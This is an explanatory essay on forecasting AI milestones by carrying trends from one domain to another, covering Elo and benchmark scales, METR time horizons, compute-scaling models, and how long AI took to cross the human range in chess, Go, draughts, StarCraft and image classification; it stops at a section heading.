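# Forecasting AI Milestones from Trends in Other Domains

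## What it means to forecast one domain from another

In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, forecast that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He argued from chess, where faster hardware had made programs stronger by letting them look further ahead, and he expected the same method to work for Go.

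Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often use cross-domain extrapolation, which means estimating when AI will reach a milestone in one domain from a trend in another. A milestone is a stated level of performance on a stated task, such as beating the world champion at Go. A forecaster could have used the trend in computer chess to estimate when a program would reach that milestone. Chess would then be the source domain, where the trend has already been observed, and Go would be the target domain, whose future is in question. Forecasters use this method mostly when the target domain has no usable trend of its own, perhaps because the test is new or because every program still scores close to zero.

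Extending a trend within its own domain is easier than forecasting one domain from another. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this for chess in the first edition of their AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. Their forecast assumed little more than that the chess trend would continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that trend extrapolation takes such continuity for granted and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasting Go from chess also assumes continuity, and it further assumes that the two games are alike in whatever respect the forecast relies on.

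### What a forecaster can carry over

The simplest thing to borrow from another domain is a rate of improvement, such as points gained per year or, for a quantity that grows exponentially, the calendar time it takes to double (its doubling time). For example, a forecaster might expect Go programs to gain 50 rating points a year because chess programs did. This only makes sense if a point represents the same improvement in both fields, which often nobody has checked.

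Forecasters can use the time between landmarks to compare domains that lack a common performance scale. They count the years that the source domain took to get from one landmark to another, say from strong amateur to champion, and assume the target domain will take equally long. One such interval is the crossing time, the number of years that AI took, or is expected to take, to pass through the human range, which is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human. The landmarks still have to match. If "strong amateur" means a weekend player in one game and a near-professional in the other, the two intervals start at different skill levels.

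Some forecasters carry over a fixed lag instead. For example, if Go programs reached amateur strength twenty years after chess programs did, these forecasters would expect them to reach champion strength twenty years after chess programs did, too. This method needs only one matched pair of dates, which makes it attractive when data are scarce. But it is rigid, because it assumes the lag stays the same regardless of changes in funding or hardware.

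Hsu instead based his forecast on a relation between performance and an input, computing power, which he carried over from chess. His article in IEEE Spectrum says that a brute-force chess program, which works through the legal moves rather than picking out promising ones, gained 200 to 300 rating points for each additional ply (one move by one player) that it searched. A program by David Slate and Larry Atkins had shown the effect in the 1970s. They estimated its rating at 1400 to 1600, but after they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. When researchers fit a formula to such a relation, with computing power, data or model size as the input, they call it a scaling law.

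Such a relation contains no dates, so the forecaster must also forecast how fast the input will grow in the target domain. Some evidence exists for this second forecast. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and fourfold a year is a doubling every six months. The relation itself is the weak point. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) objected that good algorithms can make up for missing hardware, and hardware for crude algorithms, so the same performance may go with very different amounts of computation. Hsu's own account of chess partly supports this objection, since better evaluation of positions and more selective search had also raised ratings. A forecaster who credits the whole gain to computing power will apply too steep a relation to the target domain.

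### Scales, and why a straight line on one is a curve on another

Every one of these forecasts depends on how people measure performance. For games the usual measure is the Elo rating, a score whose differences predict the expected result between two players. With R<sub>a</sub> and R<sub>b</sub> for the ratings of players a and b, the expected score of player a is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

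where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player 200 points ahead expects 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of about 10 to 1. The physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system, worked with the normal curve rather than this formula, but the two give nearly the same numbers.

Elo (1978) says in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that the number assigned to any level of skill is arbitrary and that only differences between ratings have real significance. He kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American chess players were already used to it. So a 2000 rating in chess can't be compared with a 2000 rating in Go unless someone has anchored both scales to the same sort of player.

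Differences between ratings carry over from one domain to another better than the ratings themselves, though not perfectly. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million tournament games and found it largely accurate, apart from an advantage for White worth about 35 points. But in lopsided games between humans, the weaker player did somewhat better than the formula predicts, while in games between chess engines the weaker side did worse. So even within chess, a 200-point gap means something slightly different for engines than for people.

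Most AI tests outside games give a percentage score, the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Percentages are easy to read and treacherous to extrapolate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of an AI model on a test as

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C-D)), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

with C for the model's capability, D for the difficulty of the test and α for a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks is spread. C is a shared capability score: one number per AI model, estimated from its results on many different tests. The function σ is S-shaped, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. (Elo's expected score has the same S shape, with the rating difference in place of C − D.)

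If capability rises by one unit a year, from three units below the test's difficulty to three above, and α = 1, the yearly scores are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. Although capability rises at a constant rate, a forecaster who draws a straight line through the 5 and the 12 will expect to wait more than five further years for 50%, when it is two years away. A forecaster who extends the line through 27, 50 and 73 will predict a score above 100% within two years.

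Differences in slope between tests also cause forecasting errors. Near the middle of the curve, one unit of capability adds about 25 percentage points to the score on a test with α = 1 and about 50 on a test with α = 2. Applying the first test's "25 points a year" to the second gives the wrong date even if capability grows at the same pace in both.

A test is saturated at the top of the curve, where scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. Scores near the bottom are just as uninformative, and they matter more for cross-domain work because a target domain worth forecasting is often one where models still fail at nearly everything. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably somewhat too high, because they have so few results from models that do well on them.

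The remaining scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs for it, and researchers estimate the horizon from tasks on which they have timed human professionals. The time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, and it has tended to grow exponentially. Sarma and colleagues report a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace in the more recent data. Straight-line extrapolation gives forecasts that are too low when growth is exponential, whereas near saturation it gives forecasts that are too high. If a one-hour horizon doubles to two hours in seven months and keeps doubling at that rate, it reaches 16 hours 28 months from the start, but a straight line through the first two points gives only 5 hours.

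The same trend has a different shape on each of these scales. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizon, exp(3.69C − 4.58), and found that the capability of leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year. That rate multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, doubling it roughly every four months (the paper gives "around 5 months" in its main text and about 4 in the footnote containing the calculation). The conversion is approximate because it relies on a correlation, though a fairly good one, with an R² of 0.85. The trend is therefore a straight line in capability, an exponential in task length, and an S-curve in the percentage score on any single test. A forecast that progress in the target will "continue at the same rate" is not definite until the forecaster specifies the scale.

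### An invented example

In a made-up example, the best program in a source game stood at 1500 Elo in year 0 and gained 50 points a year until year 26, when it reached 2800, the level of the best human. Its computing power doubled every year. In the target game, it is now year 40, the best program stands at 2000, and the best human at 2900. When will the program match the best human?

A forecaster who carries over the rate of 50 points a year predicts that the remaining 900 points will take 18 years. One who carries over the interval predicts 16 years, because the source program took that long to get from 2000 to the best human's rating. The forecasts differ only because the target's champion is rated 100 points higher than the source's, and that difference may not mean anything, since the zero of each scale is arbitrary.

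Forecasting from computing power gives a much earlier date. In the source game, each doubling of computing power came with a gain of 50 points, so a gain of 900 points would take 18 doublings. If a large company has just taken up the target game and will double the program's computing power every six months, 18 doublings will take 9 years.

In the example, suppose the target program reached 1500 in year 25, 25 years after the source program. If that lag stayed fixed, the target program would match the best human in year 51, 11 years from now. But it reached 2000 only in year 40, 30 years after the source program, and a 30-year lag would put the match with the best human 16 years from now. The lag has already grown by five years, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume it will stay fixed.

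| What the forecaster uses | Working | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Rate: 50 points a year | 900 ÷ 50 | 18 |
| Interval: from 2000 to the best human | 800 ÷ 50 | 16 |
| Lag, measured at 2000 | year 26 + 30 − 40 | 16 |
| Lag, measured at 1500 | year 26 + 25 − 40 | 11 |
| Relation: 50 points per doubling | 18 doublings × 0.5 | 9 |
| The target's own trend, with nothing carried over | 900 ÷ 33.3 | 27 |

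These forecasters reach different dates because they chose to carry over different things from the same history. None of them made an arithmetic mistake.

The forecasts of 18 and 9 years differ because the source program's 50 points a year came from gaining 50 points per doubling of computing power, with one doubling a year. Anyone who carries over the yearly rate also carries over the source domain's growth in computing power, usually without saying so. Both methods would give 18 years if the target's computing power also doubled yearly, but the relation would give 36 if it doubled only every two years.

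The target's own record can help decide between them. The target gained 500 points in the last 15 years, or about 33 a year. If its computing power doubled every 18 months over that time, the relation fits the record exactly, and the rate of 50 a year does not. That would be a decent reason, though not proof, to prefer 9 years, so long as the new spending arrives. Suppose half of the source program's gain came from better programming that accumulated year by year, regardless of hardware. Then the target would gain 25 points from each of two doublings a year plus 25 from programming, or 75 a year in all, and the forecast would be 12 years.

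### What makes such a forecast scorable

Many AI forecasts have been of little use because nobody could mark them right or wrong. A forecaster has to give a date or, better, a probability distribution over dates. Muehlhauser reports a survey in which highly cited AI scientists did this for "high-level machine intelligence". Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. A forecast of "within ten years" with no probability attached is harder to judge, because a reader can't tell whether a miss was bad luck or bad forecasting.

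An outsider has to be able to check whether the milestone has been reached. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that Russell and Norvig did well where most others failed perhaps because their target, a chess rating, was much more specific than "machine intelligence". Muehlhauser showed how the vaguer term could be made precise, as a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of those numbers may move the date a long way. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor, although the two ideas sound similar. Sarma and colleagues also note that a forecasting platform has to narrow a broad goal to make it checkable,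 and that the narrow version is generally easier to reach, so its forecast date is earlier.

The forecaster should also state which source domain the forecast relies on, what was carried over from it, and on what scale. Muehlhauser found that almost nobody did so in enough detail for a critic to locate the disagreement. When he talked another forecaster out of part of their argument, their overall date rarely changed, and he suspected that the part had never affected the date. Hsu, by contrast, said he was counting on brute-force search, so a reader can compare his method with the program described in Google Research's *AlphaGo*, which beat a professional Go player 5–0 in October 2015 using general machine learning techniques. Readers should therefore grade his reasoning separately from his date.

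## Why a trend might carry over, and why it might not

Hsu's forecast for Go relied on three premises, and any cross-domain extrapolation needs them in some form:

1. Both domains improve because of the same inputs, such as computing power, money or general-purpose algorithms.
2. Forecasters measure performance in both domains on comparable scales.
3. The target's tasks share the features that made progress possible in the source.

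A forecaster who is wrong about inputs or scales will probably get the date wrong. Being wrong about task features is worse, because the kind of progress seen in the source domain may never lead to the milestone.

### Do the same inputs drive both domains?

Hardware is the easiest input to share, since any program can run on a faster chip. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better computers. If he was right, AI improves in every domain as the price of computation falls.

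Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model along these lines. They took the time horizon that METR, a research organization, measures mostly on software tasks, and asked what would happen to it if computing power grew more slowly. The model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used to train a model, and E is the computing power used for experiments. A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on C, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. Under the second equation, algorithms improve faster when a company runs more experiments, but each further percentage gain gets harder as A rises.

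Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to A<sup>−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>. That rate can stay constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and Whitfill and colleagues argue that it moves most of the way there within months. Suppose also that F is a power law, so that Y rises as (AC)<sup>γ</sup>, and that training and experiments keep constant shares of all research computing power. Then, with g for a growth rate,

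$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

The factors multiplying g<sub>compute</sub> are constant, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the horizon. The paper gives values of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, the horizon doubles about every seven months if computing power quadruples every year, and nearly every fourteen months if computing power only doubles every year.

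A lot depends on what limits research into algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the limit is experiments, not researchers. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human labor barely changed the result.

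They also assume, on modest evidence, that the power law holds beyond their data. They compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in one family share their algorithms and differ mainly in computing power. A single slope fitted both families well (R² of 0.91), but the trend leveled off at the top. If the leveling is real, a slowdown in spending growth would cause a longer delay. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late rather than two.

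The paper covers one domain, but its first equation also shows how much shared inputs help a forecaster. Suppose two domains draw on the same A and C, with an exponent of 0.45 in the source and 0.15 in the target. The target's horizon then always grows a third as fast as the source's. Because the two trends speed up and slow down together, a forecaster can carry over a slowdown more safely than a growth rate. Anyone who applies the source's doubling time to the target will overestimate its growth rate by a factor of three.

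The premise is weakest for algorithms. Chess and Go programs of the 1990s could run on the same chips, but a better way of evaluating chess positions did nothing for Go. The best reply is that a single general-purpose model is now tested in many fields, so an improvement to the model can raise its scores in all of them. Ho and colleagues could summarize a model's results on many tests with one capability number, which is consistent with this reply, but their fit doesn't show whether computing power or something else raised the number.

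### Can rating points and hours of work share a scale?

AI agents are systems that work through many-step tasks on their own. Two simple models of why they fail at long tasks show how to connect a game rating to a task length.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of skilled human work. If T is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

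$$P = e^{-(\ln 2)\,t/T} = 2^{-t/T}$$

In Ord's model, an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the half-life T is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance at one day's work has a 25% chance at two days' work. The model fits METR's data well, which Ord took as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents seldom recover after failing one.

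Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, simplified differently. A longer task is more likely to contain one really hard step, so he let the hardest step decide. Give the task n<sub>T</sub> random numbers and the model n<sub>M</sub>, all from the same distribution, and count the task as done if the model holds the largest. Every one of the n<sub>M</sub> + n<sub>T</sub> numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so

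$$P = \frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T} = \frac{1}{1+n_T/n_M}$$

This is the Elo formula in other symbols. If a model rated R<sub>M</sub> "plays" a task rated R<sub>T</sub>, the two formulas agree when

$$R_M - R_T = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{n_M}{n_T}$$

Doubling n<sub>M</sub> therefore adds 400 × 0.301, or about 120 points, to the model's rating. It also gives the model a two-thirds chance of completing a task that it used to complete half the time. Hilton also assumes that n<sub>T</sub> is proportional to the time a human needs. A task ten times as long is then rated 400 points higher, and each doubling of the time horizon adds about 120 points to the model's rating. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the rating rises by about 206 points a year.

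Those points are measured against tasks, though, and the algebra doesn't make them equal to points measured against chess players. Computing power may offer a closer link. In experiments on the board game Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's computing power also won about two-thirds of its games.

The two models nearly agree on tasks close to the horizon and disagree badly on long ones:

| Task length ÷ 50% horizon | Success if the failure rate is constant | Success if the hardest step decides |
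|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 92% | 89% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 11% |

To distinguish a constant failure rate from Hilton's model, researchers need results on tasks many times longer than an agent's horizon. If an agent attempted fifty tasks, each eight times as long as its horizon, a constant failure rate would most likely produce no successes, while Hilton's model would produce five or six.

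Nobody has such tasks for the best agents. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Older agents with short horizons are easier to test, but errors in the measured task lengths can distort their results. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If some "eight-hour" tasks really take two hours, an agent with a constant failure rate will complete more of them than expected for eight-hour tasks, and will seem to follow Hilton's curve. Ord pointed out that pooling tasks with different risks per minute has a similar effect.

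A test could avoid both problems by joining two tasks, each of which the agent completes half the time, and requiring it to complete both. This wouldn't require knowing the human times. A constant failure rate predicts 25% success, while Hilton's model predicts 33%, because one lucky draw by the agent can beat both tasks.

The evidence so far favors Hilton's curve over a constant failure rate. If he is right, the slope of success against the logarithm of task length should be about 1 for every model. He found slopes in METR's data of 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 AI models and 0.56 for humans, and attributed the shortfall to noisy task lengths. METR later tested about a dozen curves on groups of tasks held out from the fit. An S-curve with one slope for all models predicted best, ahead of one with a separate slope for each model.

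Ord himself dropped the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve, which one can write as

$$P = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

In a Weibull model, the failure rate is constant when the shape parameter k is 1. Hamilton found k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, so the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. For tasks eight times as long as the 50% horizon, k = 0.6 gives a success rate of 9%, close to Hilton's 11%.

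The conversion between Elo and task length is therefore roughly usable near a 50% success rate. If the slope is 0.75 rather than 1, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to 90 Elo points rather than 120. The conversion is not usable at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's S-curve gives, and that the data don't show which is right. Extrapolation has the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four models that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

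A deeper objection is that the time a task takes people may not measure its difficulty for a machine. Ord observed in 2025 that AI systems failed at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments but quickly finished rote mathematics that would take people a very long time. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* contrasts a clean two-hour problem with a fuzzy one. If models do worse on the fuzzy one, the time horizon depends on which kind of problem the testers collected.

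*BRIDGE* (2026) first derives task difficulty from how well models do, and only then calibrates the result to human time. It argues that METR's method for other domains relies on rules of thumb specific to each test. This approach may well measure difficulty better. But two tasks that are equally difficult today can still respond very differently to further progress, which a measure of difficulty can't show.

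### Do the tasks share what made progress possible?

Games suit machines unusually well. Fixed rules let a chess or Go program list every legal move. The program can play millions of simulated games because each one requires only computation, and the rules determine who has won, so no human has to judge. Together, these features allow self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. It always has an opponent of its own strength and needs no human games to learn from.

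Other domains have some of these features and lack others. Code takes little effort to run and often has tests that score it, but a software project has no fixed list of legal moves and no opponent. Mathematics has rules and, with formal proofs, automatic scoring. Household robotics has few of these features. A simulator only approximates a real kitchen, trials in a real one are slow, and a person has to judge whether the kitchen is clean.

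METR's tasks are more like games than most paid work is. Ord lists the differences that METR's researchers acknowledge: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, and limits on resources are loose. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tests how much such features matter within the suite. It compares how well AI models do on each task with how well the task's length predicts they will do, then relates the difference to about 25 task features, such as having an exact score that is easy to compute or being close to the training data. If models do better than predicted on tasks with such a score, a forecaster should subtract that surplus before extending the trend to work without one.

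The classic warning against ignoring such differences is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His essay *The Universal Robot* describes how researchers learned this. By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. People find picking up blocks easier than calculus, so anyone extrapolating from the calculus programs would have expected a working robot almost at once.

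Moravec argues in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that computers do arithmetic with as few operations as possible, whereas people calculate laboriously, so a weak computer can outperform a person. Human vision does far more processing, many times a second, so matching it takes a far more powerful computer.

This explanation also contains a reply to the paradox. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that the computers in robotics laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) through the 1980s, because progress made them cheaper instead of more powerful. Their power began to rise around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS by the middle of the decade, and robots began to manage tasks like fast long-distance driving. On his account, robotics depended on computing power, as chess and calculus did, but needed more of it. The trend does carry over, but with a delay that forecasters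 cannot estimate if they judge difficulty by what people find hard.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against extrapolating from early progress in AI. In one area after another, he saw "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties." Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but the same kind of search did worse in chess, where the number of possible lines of play grows much faster. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a reduced board. The next year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice.

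Machine translation followed the same pattern. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few remaining were very hard. Dreyfus traced the optimism to a belief that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. That belief is the most sweeping form of the premise about task features. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he objected by analogy that climbing a hill gives a person no reason to think that more climbing will get them to the sky.

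Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that failing to imagine how an algorithm could work is no evidence that none exists. He also dismissed Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess as muddled. Both sides were partly right about chess. Simon's date was wrong by thirty years, but Deep Blue did beat the world champion, and it did so by search, so the early programs had been progress toward that result. By 2012 Dreyfus saw no reason to think that AI was progressing toward its goal. That is hard to reconcile with METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, though he could have argued that longer horizons don't bring AI closer to that goal.

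His objection is strongest when a forecaster has one or two early successes and no measure of how much progress remains. Thirty years of chess ratings, for example, are much better evidence than a win over a beginner. In cross-domain extrapolation, the long record comes from the source domain, and the target domain often has only one or two early successes.

### Aircraft, solar panels and the size of the error

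People were forecasting one technology from another long before anyone did it for AI. In a 1962 report for the US Air Force, Ralph Lenz compared the speeds of military and transport aircraft over time. Transport speeds had followed military speeds with a lag of some years, so he used military speeds to predict transport speeds. This use of a fixed lag is called lead-lag forecasting. Forecasts no further ahead than the lag don't require extrapolating the military trend, because they use speeds that military aircraft have already reached.

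Military and passenger aircraft satisfied two of the premises about as well as any two domains can. They drew on the same research into engines and airframes, and their speed is measured in the same way. But air forces would pay far more for speed than airlines, which had to cover their costs by selling seats. Combat aircraft passed the speed of sound in the 1950s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but ordinary airliners remained subsonic.

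Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, carried something different from one technology to another, namely the size of forecasting errors. They collected cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year they pretended not to know what came next and forecast later costs from the preceding few years. In their basic model the logarithm of cost, y, changes every year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n:

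$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Shocks add up, so one bad year shifts the whole future path. Let K be the standard deviation of the shocks, and suppose the forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the estimated K², is

$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds to the forecast error every year, and the fraction in front allows for error in the estimate of K. When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back (τ > m), the drift term is larger, and the main risk is having the slope wrong. With m = 5, the squared error is 2.4 at one year and 60 at ten, so the typical error grows fivefold. Future shocks alone would make it grow about threefold.

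Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tends to persist into the next. A corrected formula matched well. However, the check makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement over their whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which a forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude.

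The 53 technologies improved at very different rates. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year and aluminum costs by about 2%, so using one's rate to forecast the other would have produced large errors, even though the same formula described the forecast errors for both. Technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks. If that holds for AI, a steep trend is a reason to use wider error bars.

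A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested whether knowing an input improves forecasts by comparing forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts based on calendar time. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. We would expect this when production grows steadily, because the date then provides nearly the same information as the input. By the same logic, the model of Whitfill and colleagues should be more accurate than a plain trend line only if the growth of computing power changes.

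The error formula also suggests a rough test of when to borrow a trend. Estimating the target's drift from its own m years of data leaves an error variance of K²/m. Borrowing the source's drift leaves the same term calculated from the source's longer record, plus d², where d is the typical difference between the true drifts of the two domains. If K is 0.3 in both domains, and the target has three years of data and the source twenty, the error variance is 0.03 using the target's own record and 0.0045 + d² using the source's. Borrowing therefore reduces the error variance only if d is below about 0.16 a year in natural logarithms. A forecaster with no data in the target has to borrow anyway, and over ten years a difference of 0.16 a year compounds to a factor of five.

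## How long AI took to pass through the human range in games

Forecasters can more safely apply a trend from one domain to another when the two are similar, and games have the longest records for measuring how much domains differ. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published how long AI took to pass through the human range in several games and in image classification. The times ranged from three years to almost fifty.

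| Domain | Start, and the evidence for it | End, and the evidence for it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a graph by Moravec, which gives no source, shows a program at about 800 Elo | 2006: the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov | about 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki | 2017: AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | over 30 |
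| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956, 1961 at the latest: Arthur Samuel showed his program on television | 1994: the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew | about 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | 1998: private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs | 2018: AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 | about 21 |
| Image classification | 2012: AlexNet made fewer errors than the median of five volunteers | 2015: ResNet made fewer errors than one trained annotator | 3 |

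The crossing of the human range ends at a high professional level for StarCraft and at the level of a trained person for image classification, so neither reaches the level of the best human.

### How firm the dates are

Estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range in chess run from 40 to 56 years, depending on which graph is used for the start and which event for the end, even though players' ratings should make chess an easy case. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the start from Moravec's graph and sets aside another graph that has a program above 1000 Elo in about 1950. Neither graph gives sources. For the end, the paper uses the year a program's rating passed the highest human rating, on the grounds that winning one match in 1997 didn't make Deep Blue stronger than Kasparov overall. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*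 dates superhuman chess to that match.

Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov is also poor evidence for the 2006 date, or for any other particular year, because Rybka's rating comes from a Swedish list that pits programs against one another on standard hardware, while Kasparov earned his against people. The list also leaves out purpose-built machines like Deep Blue. Programs are nonetheless stronger than people today. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts the program Stockfish nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak rating.

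In Go, the start of the crossing is harder to date than the end. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) bases the start date partly on estimates from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program and warned that the early data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. The estimates suggest only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing could have taken 30 to 49 years.

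Grace took more care in dating the end of the human range. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in a three-game match didn't prove that it was the better player, but in October 2017 a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. This is an Elo lead of about 363 points, so if the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half.

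Later research contradicted that argument's assumption that strength in Go is a single quantity. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. Its best-known tactic was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capture the ring, a threat KataGo detected too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the tactic and in 2023 used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. If "superhuman" means winning an ordinary match against the best player, Go's crossing ended in 2017. If it means that no human can reliably win, the crossing had lasted at least 36 years by 2023 and had not ended.

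For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that AI reached beginner level in 1956 from a television demonstration of Samuel's program and a story that the program raised IBM's share price. AI Impacts calls the data somewhat unreliable. Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM and Dreyfus described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion, but he didn't win that title until 1966. At the top of the human range, Chinook never won a game that would settle whether it was better than Tinsley, who withdrew because he had cancer. A stricter end point is 2007, when researchers worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position, which would make the crossing as long as 51 years.

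AI crossed the human range fastest in image classification, which also has the least human data. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at the category of each. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases beginner level on five volunteers, who were people at AI Impacts and a few friends. They scored from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, and AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The trained level comes from a single annotator, whose error rate was 5.1%. If the best volunteer set the beginner level instead of the median one, the crossing would start in 2013 or 2014 and last a year or two.

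An independent project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, counted the same annotator as an average human and defined superhuman performance as half the annotator's error rate. It therefore concluded that AI took from 2013 to 2017 to cross the human range. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, rejects the claim that programs passed people in 2015. According to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), people still recognized objects better than models in real applications, regardless of the models' scores on datasets.

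Except in StarCraft, these disputes rarely change a game's crossing time by more than about 20 years, and they don't reduce a 40-year crossing to four years.

### What AlphaStar won

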